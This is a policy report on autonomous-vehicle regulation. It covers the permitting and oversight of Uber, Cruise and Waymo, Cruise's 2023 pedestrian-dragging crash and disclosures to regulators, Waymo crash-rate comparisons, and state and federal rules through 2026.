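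By November 2019 only 16 companies had filed a report. By January of that year California had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator, so at least 46 permit holders had not filed. The reports varied widely in topics and detail. Uber filed its first in November 2018, more than seven months after the crash.

The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the reports mandatory and evaluate them, checking among other things how each company kept its operators attentive. It asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and operator inattention, and to have experts review the application before granting a permit. It asked the national association of motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same. In June 2019, 21 states had no rules for such testing.

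The NTSB can't compel anyone to follow its advice, and NHTSA had already turned down a similar idea. After an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had asked NHTSA to verify that driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot worked only in the conditions they were designed for. NHTSA answered that it had "no current plans" to do so and would act if it found a defect. The NTSB's chairman, Sumwalt, called this reactive approach misguided in his Senate testimony, *Highly Automated Vehicles* (2019). NHTSA began requiring crash reports for automated vehicles in 2021, but these come after the harm, and the NTSB had wanted a review before testing.

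Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, which Ducey called "an unquestionable failure" to put public safety first. That October he created an institute to research automated vehicles and advise on policy. But the state did not require companies to apply before testing, and in November 2019 the NTSB found that any other company could still test there exactly as Uber had. In 2021 the legislature wrote much of the March 2018 order into law. According to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2813*, the bill passed the House 59 to 0 and the Senate 26 to 1.

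Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, made more changes. In July 2018 it published guidance under which a company testing above 25 mph needs either a second person in the front of the car or extra training for a lone operator. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied. None was approved at first, and each had to supply more information or explain its plans further. This suggests that even a modest review can find gaps in companies' applications.

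### Did Uber benefit from Waymo's record?

Uber was the weaker developer. Ars Technica reported, in an article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2018), that insiders had long seen Uber as a "laggard". This does not show that Uber got onto Arizona's roads because of Waymo.

When Arizona officials opened the roads to test cars in 2015 and 2016, they talked mostly about jobs, research and innovation. Their safety claims were about what the technology might one day do. An article from the Arizona Department of Transportation said that autonomous vehicles could "virtually eliminate crashes", which had killed 891 people in the state in 2015. That argument did not depend on Google's driving record. Google's years of testing may have reassured officials, but they did not cite its record in their main announcements.

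Waymo probably had more influence on the March 2018 order. It was already running cars in Arizona with nobody behind the wheel (Randazzo 2018, *Gov. Ducey*), and it planned to open a driverless taxi service there that year. According to Phoenix New Times' *New Rules*, Ducey's chief of staff, Kirk Adams, attributed the new order to the industry's rapid progress and growing mileage over the previous 12 to 18 months, and to new federal guidelines. So progress that was largely Waymo's helped justify rules that covered every company. But the new permission was for cars without a person inside. Uber's car had an operator, so it could have made the same trip under the 2015 order.

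Arizona had therefore given a class permission, but there is little sign that Uber received it because of another company's record. The state tested no companies, so Uber did not need another company's evidence.

A separate test like California's might not have stopped Uber, which by the time of the 2018 crash had the permit it needed and was also testing in San Francisco. A rule like Pennsylvania's would have had a better chance. Uber was running cars at up to 45 mph with one person inside, so it would have had to add a second person or improve its training. A second person would probably have objected to the operator streaming a television show. However, Pennsylvania wrote its rule with the Tempe crash in mind, and it had no guidance when Uber was testing there before the crash.

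### Uber's reforms and the sale

Uber stopped all its road tests after the crash. It resumed them on December 20, 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Volvo's automatic braking now stayed on. Engineers had taken about nine months to solve the problem that had led Uber to switch it off, by changing the frequency of Uber's radars and settling which system's braking commands took priority.

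Uber also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions, to account for people crossing outside crosswalks and to brake in an emergency without the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

Uber's organizational changes may have mattered more. The company set up a safety department independent of the development teams, hired experienced people to run it, and let any employee ask for testing to stop. It also began building a formal company-wide system for finding and managing risks, which it expected to finish by 2024. In December 2020, with that work unfinished, Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, another self-driving developer.

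## Cruise's robotaxi permits in California, 2021–2024

Cruise, a San Francisco company that General Motors bought in 2016, held the kind of California permit that Uber had refused to apply for. Two state agencies had separately approved its driverless taxi service before one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet in October 2023.

### Two agencies, several permits

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's cars can safely drive themselves on public roads. It issues separate permits for testing with a person at the wheel, testing without one, and deployment, which allows commercial service. It also approves the streets, hours, speeds and weather in which each company's cars may operate.

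A robotaxi company needed permission from both the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates companies that carry passengers. By the end of 2020, the Commission had created four kinds of permit.

| Commission permit | Safety driver in the car | Fares |
|---|---|---|
| Drivered Pilot | Yes | No |
| Driverless Pilot | No | No |
| Drivered Deployment | Yes | Yes |
| Driverless Deployment | No | Yes |

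CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), the decision on Waymo's application, lists what a company had to submit for Driverless Deployment:

- proof of a DMV deployment permit, along with the ordinary permit for charter carriers
- a statement that a car typical of its fleet had operated on California roads for at least 30 days since the DMV issued that permit
- a plan for telling passengers that the car had no driver and letting them decline the ride
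- a Passenger Safety Plan, which covered emergencies, hostile people, complaints and access for disabled passengers

Every applicant therefore had to provide its own documents, but the Commission did not require a particular crash rate. In 2020 it had declined to set performance targets until the industry was more mature. Its staff checked that the application was complete and that the safety measures the company described were reasonable.

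The 30 days on the road were a weak test of safety. A car driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover 18,000 miles in that time. Even if it never crashed, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 167 crashes per million miles. The Commission left the technical safety of the cars to the DMV.

Cruise began offering driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021. In February 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission let both Cruise and Waymo charge for rides with a safety driver (Insurance Journal, *California Allows Cruise, Waymo Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service*, 2022). Cruise could operate from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. at up to 30 miles per hour, while Waymo could drive at up to 65.

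That June, Cruise received the state's first Driverless Deployment permit. It covered 30 cars on selected streets, again only at night and at no more than 30 miles per hour, and not in heavy rain or fog. The limits were meant to reduce the harm if something went wrong and to let regulators see how the cars performed before the service grew, according to Fortune's *Cruise taxis can now charge passengers for driverless rides in San Francisco* (2022). The city's fire department and transport agencies had jointly submitted formal comments on the draft permit (San Francisco, 2022).

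### The votes of August 10, 2023

In December 2022 Cruise asked for permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, at any hour and at up to 35 miles per hour. Waymo applied the same week for its first Driverless Deployment permit. The Commission approved both requests on August 10, 2023, by 3 votes to 1, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). Genevieve Shiroma cast the dissenting vote, as Auto Connected Car News' *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (2023) reported.

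Both companies could already give free driverless rides anywhere in the city at any time. The decisions let them charge for those rides, which gave them a reason to run more cars. Waymo had 250 cars in the city, and Cruise had 300 at night and 100 by day, according to Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco* (2023). The Commission set no limit on either fleet.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) considered Cruise and Waymo separately. Its decision on Cruise, *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), cites Cruise's own collisions and safety plan, and its decision on Waymo cites Waymo's.

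| | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Safety record the Commission cited | Five collisions under its paid driverless permit since June 2022, none causing injury | No driverless collision causing injury in California |
| Miles in the city's six-month analysis | 790,000 | 1.9 million |
| Injury collisions the city apparently counted | 4 | 2 |
| Limits on hours, streets within San Francisco or fleet size | None | None |

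The Commission also wrote that none of Cruise's reported incidents had caused bodily harm to passengers or the public, but its own appendix includes a driverless Cruise crash with reported injuries. In June 2022 a Cruise car stopped partway through a left turn, and a speeding Toyota Prius going straight from a turn lane hit it. People in both vehicles were treated for what the report called allegedly minor injuries. The Prius driver may well have been at fault, and the crash may have happened under a different permit from the one covered by the figure of five collisions.

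San Francisco's transport agencies objected to both applications, but their evidence was mostly about Cruise. Between May 29 and December 31, 2022, people called 911 about 92 incidents of driverless cars stopping where they should not, and the large majority involved Cruise cars. Cruise cars had blocked buses and light rail vehicles, obstructed a fire engine on its way to an emergency and run over a fire hose. The city said most of the incidents it had documented did not involve Waymo, but it could not tell whether Waymo's cars were better or had driven less.

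The city asked the Commission to keep the paid service out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, to let the fleets grow only in steps, and to publish measures of how ready the cars were. Los Angeles' transport department wanted performance standards that each company would have to meet before expanding.

The Commission called the incidents concerning but described the city's examples as "anecdotes" that were not robust enough to change its decision. It said the city was trying to reopen the 2020 rules, and that the Commission would collect better data through a separate process. It also did not change the approved streets and hours, because the DMV had set them. In earlier comments on the Cruise decision, San Francisco had complained that the Commission was pointing to the DMV's approvals as though it had no power to address the hazards itself.

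The city had also estimated each company's rate of injury collisions and compared it with the average for human drivers. The Commission rejected both estimates because the city had relied on few miles of driving, used a national average that did not account for the type of road, and ignored who was to blame. These objections were reasonable. Other vehicles had rear-ended the Cruise car in three of Cruise's four collisions, according to the Commission, and one of Waymo's two involved no contact with the Waymo car.

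Cruise could be compared directly with Waymo, without a national average. On the city's figures, Cruise had about 5.1 injury collisions per million miles and Waymo about 1.1, in the same city and over periods of the same length. If their true rates had been equal, Cruise would have had at least four of the six collisions about 7% of the time. This is weak evidence against Cruise, and it also matters who was to blame for the collisions. But it was a good reason to ask for more data before giving both companies the same freedom to expand.

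The Commission showed some awareness of the difference between the two companies. The Cruise decision includes a paragraph on driverless cars running over fire hoses and disrupting emergency scenes, and the same part of the Waymo decision does not. Much of the remaining text is identical, including the statement that the company had "demonstrated its commitment to passenger safety". Commissioner John Reynolds, who voted on both, acknowledged in the CPUC (2023) announcement that regulators still lacked the data to compare driverless cars with human drivers.

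On August 16, San Francisco (2023) asked the Commission to suspend Cruise's new authorization, and it filed a similar motion about Waymo. In a later challenge to the Waymo decision, SFMTA, the city's transport agency, said driverless cars had interfered with firefighters and other emergency workers more than 50 times by August 7. The city used the same total in its challenge to the Cruise decision. The total combined both companies' incidents, which made the case against Waymo look stronger and the case against Cruise less specific.

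### The crash at Fifth and Market

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light in downtown San Francisco. When the light turned green, both crossed Market Street. A woman was walking across the far side of the intersection against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour without braking, threw her in front of the Cruise car and drove away.

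Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why its car behaved as it did. Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024) includes Exponent's analysis and a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on what Cruise told the authorities.

The woman landed in the lane less than a second before the Cruise car reached her. The software had tracked her correctly as she crossed, but lost track of her as she tumbled. The car began to brake a quarter of a second before impact and slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles per hour. Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit her too.

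The car then stopped for less than a tenth of a second and started again. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that its collision software relied on detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane, so the software classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over out of traffic after a side impact, rather than make the emergency stop required after a frontal collision with a person.

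The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but its map showed the edge of the lane in the wrong place. It therefore drove on to find somewhere else to stop, with the woman underneath, and reached 7.7 miles per hour. It could have continued for up to 100 feet, but it stopped after about 20 because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault.

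Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. The crash began with another driver's mistake, but Cruise's software and map caused the dragging.

### What Cruise told the authorities

At 3:45 the next morning Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues in an online chat that the car had moved forward another one or two car lengths after stopping. When someone asked whether the pedestrian had been underneath, Wood said he believed so. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where staff discussed this. At 6:28 someone posted a 45-second video of the dragging in the chat.

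Cruise's leaders were more worried about news reports that blamed their car for the crash and left out the Nissan. The company showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging. Its press staff also told them that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian, and kept saying so into the afternoon, when senior members of the press team knew it was false. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the crash an "edge case", and he and the chief operating officer, Gil West, rejected a suggestion to take the fleet off the road until engineers had fixed the fault.

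Cruise briefed several public bodies that day. Its staff planned to play the 45-second video and answer any questions, which they described as letting the video speak for itself.

| Public body | First briefing on October 3 | When it got or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, the federal road safety agency | Online meeting; the video kept freezing | October 3, about three hours after the meeting began |
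| DMV and highway patrol | Meeting, partly online; the DMV and Cruise disagree about how much of the video Cruise showed | October 13, at the latest |
| Public Utilities Commission | Telephone call; no video | October 19 |
| City transport, police and fire departments | Online meeting; the video played properly | During the meeting |

Cruise staff did not volunteer at any of these briefings that the car had dragged the woman. Before the NHTSA meeting, a company lawyer had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", according to a colleague's notes. Wood showed the video at the meeting from a home computer with a poor connection. At least two participants remembered that he paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon, but its first two written reports left out the dragging. The rules required details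 of what happened after a crash. Cruise had left these reports largely to a paralegal, who said he had not known about the dragging when he wrote the first one.

According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage its officials saw ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise employees at the meeting told Quinn Emanuel the company had played the full video, and some remembered it freezing. A search of Wood's computer could not establish whether the full video had played. Afterward, one employee from the meeting reportedly said they were lucky the officials hadn't asked about the car moving. The DMV learned of the car's movement after the first stop from another government agency.

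The Commission's account also conflicts with Cruise's. A Cruise employee said he had offered to show the video during the telephone call and that the Commission's analyst had declined. The analyst swore that the employee had made no such offer. In its written answers of October 19, Cruise said that the car had tried to pull over, but not that it had dragged anyone. The Commission could learn of the dragging only by watching the accompanying video.

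Cruise's meeting with city officials shows that it could easily have informed the others. The connection was good, so the officials noticed the car's second movement and asked to see it again. They asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, and Cruise said yes.

### Suspension, investigation and penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on October 24. It suspended the deployment permit on the grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing the second movement. Under the Commission's rules, losing the DMV permit automatically suspended Cruise's paid service. The company could still test with safety drivers.

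To get its permits back, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problems. The DMV reviewed the company's conduct as well as its cars' driving. It asked for an analysis of the crash, proof that any changes worked, and an explanation of why Cruise had not provided complete data at first.

Cruise and General Motors hired Quinn Emanuel the next day. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. They blamed "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination", an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and a failure to understand what the company owed the government and the public. No senior person had taken charge of making sure every agency heard the same complete account.

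Their main argument against a cover-up was that Cruise gave the full video to NHTSA and played it for the city on the same day. Cruise had little reason to hide the dragging from the DMV while showing it to agencies that could easily pass it on. This is persuasive evidence against a plan to conceal the dragging from everyone, but weaker evidence about what individual employees did once they realized that the DMV had missed it, since they could have called the DMV that afternoon.

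Quinn Emanuel also acknowledged limits to its work. Its review was internal to the companies involved and it did not interview the regulators, so apart from documents, it had only Cruise's account of the disputed meetings. Some former employees and contractors were unavailable or declined to speak. The firm did not assess whether Cruise's cars or safety procedures were adequate, and it was still reviewing documents when it published its report in January 2024.

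Luu, a software engineer who published detailed notes on the report, thought the behavior it condemned was normal in the technology industry, and that Cruise had probably been more open than most large technology companies would have been. He may be right, but a company that puts driverless cars on public streets needs the habits of an airline or a nuclear plant, and a permit application can describe those habits without showing that the company has them.

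The consequences for Cruise accumulated over the following months:

- **October 16, 2023:** NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. It covered the crash and three other incidents.
- **Late October:** Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere it operated.
- **November 2:** Cruise recalled 950 driving systems to change how they responded after a collision.
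- **December 1:** The Commission ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face penalties for withholding information and making misleading public statements.
- **December 14:** Cruise announced that it was cutting 24% of its staff. Much of its senior leadership also left.
- **January 5, 2024:** Cruise offered to pay $75,000 to settle the Commission's case, or about $79 for each system it had recalled.

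The Commission's judge refused Cruise's request for mediation and ordered the company to file the Quinn Emanuel report with its settlement proposal. The Commission, NHTSA and the Department of Justice penalized Cruise in 2024, and General Motors then stopped developing robotaxis.

### What Cruise could have inherited

Cruise got its permits based on its own driving record, not Waymo's. It was the first company to receive a Driverless Deployment permit, more than a year before Waymo. In August 2023 the Commission again relied on Cruise's own record. Waymo also tried to keep the cases separate, arguing that the restrictions to night hours and limited streets in Cruise's first permit were irrelevant to Waymo's application.

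Cruise and Waymo had to meet the same low standard of proof. Neither had to show that its cars crashed less often than human drivers or rarely blocked emergency vehicles. Waymo therefore gained no legal advantage from doing better on either measure, and Cruise could get its permits without relying on another company's better record.

Cruise may also have benefited from general confidence in driverless cars. Supporters sent the Commission 39 letters for Cruise and 38 for Waymo. Fifteen organizations wrote for both, including the industry's trade association, several chambers of commerce and groups representing disabled people. According to the Commission's summary, supporters cited the benefits of driverless cars for safety, access and the environment. Waymo's good record may have made such claims more believable when made about Cruise, but there is no sign that they changed a commissioner's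 vote.

A stricter entry test might not have prevented the crash of October 2, 2023. Cruise said that its cars had driven more than five million miles before then without injuring a pedestrian. By the rule of three, that gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.6 pedestrian injuries per million miles. The record was self-reported and included miles with safety drivers, but a regulator would have found it reassuring. The fault appeared only in an unusual collision, so to find it, a regulator would have had to ask specifically what the car did after hitting a person lying on the ground.

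The August vote probably made little difference to that night's trip. The car had no passenger, and Cruise was already allowed to run free driverless rides downtown at 9:29 p.m. Keeping the paid service out of downtown, as the city had asked, would not have stopped those rides, but it might have reduced the number of Cruise cars there and so the chance that one would be beside the Nissan.

Cruise was mostly to blame for what followed the crash. It had qualified under its own name and then did not tell its regulators plainly what its car had done. Inspections, reporting duties and penalties for omissions help more with this than better entry tests do. California had some of these measures, but the DMV still learned of the dragging from another agency.

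The separate permits proved most useful when the DMV wanted to remove one company. On the morning of the suspension, Vogt called the DMV's director, Steve Gordon, and by his own account asked, "Is this what we want to do for the industry?" But the DMV suspended only Cruise's permits, and Waymo kept operating. A state can do this without a permit system, as Arizona did when it stopped only Uber after the Tempe crash. California's system added written grounds for the suspension and a list of what Cruise had to prove before it could return.

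## Robotaxi rules since 2024 and the use made of Waymo's record

After California suspended Cruise in October 2023, Waymo was the only company running a large driverless taxi service in the United States. It is also the only one to publish enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate its crash rate. Most public evidence about driverless cars therefore comes from Waymo, although state laws and the bills before Congress cover every company.

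### Waymo's crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crash rate with a human rate based on police records from the same areas, leaving out freeways. It adjusts the human rate to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because about a third of them are not reported to the police.

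In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, published a separate analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the descriptions of crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA. Companies had to report even trivial contact, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, which left 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars.

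| | Waymo's analysis | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |
| Reduction in San Francisco | 90% | 76% |

Teoh and colleagues found that the overall crash rate, including crashes without injuries, was 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Their figure for injury crashes is based on only 14 crashes, so its interval is wider, from 68% to 89%. Waymo's figures imply about 182 injury crashes. If the human benchmark is exactly right, the interval around Waymo's 82% reduction is about 79% to 85%.

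The human benchmark is a larger source of doubt. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found 1.27. Correcting for unreported injuries multiplies the rate by only about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference probably arises because Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive, while the IIHS study used the whole urban area. Waymo still does much better than human drivers under both methods.

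Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, about three instead of 58. It counts these crashes using police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report, so a few missing reports could change the figure noticeably.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a human-level death rate. Waymo's mileage is now close to that figure, but not without deaths. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes after about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. That is a higher rate than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles, but with only two crashes, the true rate could be less than a fifth of the average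 or more than four times the average. Waymo agrees that it can't yet draw conclusions about deaths. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, thinks that will take about two billion miles.

### Doubts about the human comparison

Robotaxis spend much of their time empty, with nobody inside to be hurt in a crash. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept in their analysis. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle are also down 82%. This is a good answer because it shows that the cars avoid violent crashes as well as injuries to their own passengers.

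The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Jang describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that partly tested this. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars made little difference. Nobody has good mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers.

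The IIHS study could not correct for speed limits because it had no mileage data for each limit. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

Koopman also argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major software update, because an old record may not describe the new system. Waymo, which drives over four million miles a week, could quickly rebuild a record of ordinary crashes, but a company with a few dozen cars could not.

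### Recalls and federal investigations

In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars could drive past stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing. It told NHTSA that it had finished installing the fix on November 17. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 17, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March, and NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion.

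Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its robotaxis*. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting a child does not raise the company's crash rate, so Waymo can have an excellent crash record and still have a dangerous fault.

Waymo has had other problems. Many of its cars stopped in San Francisco intersections during a power failure in December 2025. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Waymo issued another recall in June 2026 because its cars failed to recognize closed freeways, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026).

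### Who cites Waymo's record

Waymo's own staff often cite its safety record. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, told senators in February 2026 that its system was ten times less likely than human drivers to be in a crash causing serious injury, according to SlashGear's *Tesla And Waymo Push Back On Robotaxi Critics In Front Of The US Senate*. The company had produced this evidence itself.

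Trade groups such as the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association and NetChoice have used Waymo's record to argue for the industry as a whole. CBT News, which covers car dealers, wrote that the IIHS study gives Waymo "and the broader AV industry an independent benchmark to point to". But according to the study, its results may not apply to companies other than Waymo.

In reported remarks, the bill's supporters in Congress argue instead from what the technology might do, as Arizona's officials did a decade earlier. Senator Ted Cruz said that self-driving cars can't drive drunk or distracted, according to Medill on the Hill (2026). Representative Gus Bilirakis called them "a tool to save lives by reducing human error", according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE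 Act* (2026) also relied on a prediction, the Chamber's own forecast that widespread use could prevent 12,000 deaths a year. Waymo's results may make such claims easier to believe, but there seem to be few clear cases of a legislator citing its crash rates to justify rules for everyone.

The industry association also asked the government to raise safety requirements for all autonomous vehicles and collect safety data in a national repository, according to The Washington Times (2026). Those requests are hard to reconcile with a plan to use Waymo's record to conceal the weaknesses of other companies, although much would depend on which data companies had to provide.

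Others object to treating the industry as one driver. Joseph Young, an IIHS spokesman, told Zipper that there was not enough data on Tesla's or Zoox's driverless services "to draw any conclusions". Consumer groups opposing the House bill wrote in *Disregard for consumer safety, state and local law, and civil justice* (2026) that much about these vehicles' real-world safety was still unknown. ABC7 News' *Tesla, Waymo defend autonomous vehicle safety as Congress weighs federal standards* quotes Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, who told the senators that "the companies that develop and deploy AVs are the drivers". On that view, each company is a separate driver, and Waymo's record is little evidence of how safely Tesla's vehicles drive.

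### Tesla and Zoox

Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began removing the employee from some cars. Amazon's Zoox opened a service in Las Vegas in September 2025 using vehicles with no steering wheel. Neither company publishes mileage comparable to Waymo's.

Crash reports alone can't fill the gap. Teoh and colleagues counted 53 reported Zoox crashes from mid-2021 through 2024, and the police might have heard about ten of them. At least 48 of the 53 happened with a human supervisor in the vehicle. These counts can't give a crash rate without mileage, a limit of the federal reports that *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) also points out. The IIHS study ended before Tesla's service began.

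Companies can also withhold details from the public versions of these reports. Tesla withheld the descriptions of its Austin crashes in 2025 as confidential business information. Nearly all the descriptions in the IIHS study had something blacked out, and some were missing. Without a description, a researcher may be unable to tell a scraped bumper from a serious collision.

Even a complete description can mislead, because the company writes it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* used an AI model to identify the striking vehicle from the descriptions. In 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, the model's classification matched only seven times.

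Supervised driving adds another difficulty. Suppose that software driving alone would have c crashes per million miles, and that a supervisor prevents a share q of them. The recorded rate is then

c × (1 − q)

If the software alone would crash eight times per million miles, about twice the human rate in the IIHS study, and the supervisor prevents 90% of those crashes, the recorded rate is 0.8. That looks better than Waymo's driverless rate of 1.28, but it would rise tenfold without the supervisor.

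Supervised miles are useful for finding faults, and they reveal crashes that even a supervisor couldn't prevent. But to estimate driverless safety from them, a regulator would need to know how often the supervisor intervened and what would have happened without those interventions. The same applies to the many miles Tesla's customers have driven with its driver-assistance software, since a person had to supervise the car throughout.

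### What four states require

A company's duties before it runs a car with nobody at the wheel depend heavily on the state.

| State | What the company must do | What it must prove about its own cars |
|---|---|---|
| California | Get driverless permits from the DMV, plus a Public Utilities Commission permit to carry passengers | It must submit its own testing and safety documents, but need not show a particular crash rate |
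| Texas | Get authorization from the state's motor vehicle department | It must certify that its cars can obey traffic laws, meet federal rules and stop safely after a failure, and supply a plan for emergency workers |
| Arizona | File a written statement, and follow ride-hailing rules if it runs a taxi service | It must state that its cars meet requirements much like those in Texas |
| Florida | Meet the state's equipment and insurance rules; no driverless permit | Nothing in advance |

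None of these states lets an entrant submit Waymo's crash record in place of its own documents, but outside California an entrant needs little evidence of any kind. Florida and Arizona had both opened their roads to driverless cars by 2019, long before Waymo had its present record.

Until 2026, a company did not need Texas's permission to run driverless cars commercially. A law passed in 2025 now requires it and lets the state suspend or restrict a company whose cars endanger the public, without stopping the others. But the state still relies on the company's own statements when it first grants permission.

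### Congress and NHTSA

The main federal proposal, the SELF DRIVE Act, would set national safety standards, override state laws on autonomous vehicles and allow cars without steering wheels. A House subcommittee approved it 12 to 11 in February 2026. Debbie Dingell, one of its two original sponsors, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026).

The January draft required each company to write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that its system is safe enough. A new entrant would therefore have to gather evidence about its own cars. But Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, compared the safety case to a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". He objected that companies would have to send it to the government only on demand.

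A second bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, would let a company deploy up to 90,000 vehicles under an exemption from federal standards, up from 2,500. If NHTSA did not decide on an application within a year, the company would get the exemption automatically. Before 1962, American drug companies could similarly start selling a new drug if the FDA did not object in time. Under the bill, a company could get an exemption without anyone having judged its evidence, and without needing Waymo's record.

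Congress had not passed an autonomous vehicle law by July 2026, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze*. The Trump administration was rewriting safety standards for cars without steering wheels or pedals, with performance standards for automated driving to follow. For now, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA mostly acts afterward through investigations and recalls. *Regulating Robotaxis* contrasts this with Europe, where regulators check vehicles before they go on sale.

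### Could strict rules cost lives?

If Waymo's cars have about a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers, keeping them off the road leads to more deaths and injuries. Waymo estimates that its cars, which drive more than four million miles a week, prevent one serious-injury crash about every eight days. It also cites a RAND study, which found that introducing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

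Rules designed to guard against the worst company can also restrict the best one. A bill in Washington, D.C., would limit the number of robotaxis, including Waymo's. A New Jersey bill would require cameras and at least two other sensors, which would exclude Tesla's camera-only cars however safely they drive.

Zipper objects that convenient robotaxis could increase total driving and therefore deaths. But at Waymo's injury rate, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes rose. The objection is stronger for a company whose cars are only slightly safer than human drivers.

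RAND's argument assumes that driverless cars are at least a little safer than human drivers. It is harder to apply to an entrant with no driverless record, because the regulator still needs to find out whether the entrant's cars are safer.

A regulator can give each company its own permit instead of setting one rule for everyone. Waymo could then expand on the strength of its record while a new entrant built its own with a small fleet. For ordinary crashes, building a record need not take long. At the IIHS rates, a company as safe as Waymo would need roughly 2.3 million driverless miles to have about an 80% chance of showing that it crashed less often than human drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night could cover that distance in under six weeks, though real cars would take longer because they also have to charge and wait for passengers. A company that crashed twice as often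 as human drivers would almost certainly fail the same test, with about 19 crashes over that distance compared with nine for human drivers.

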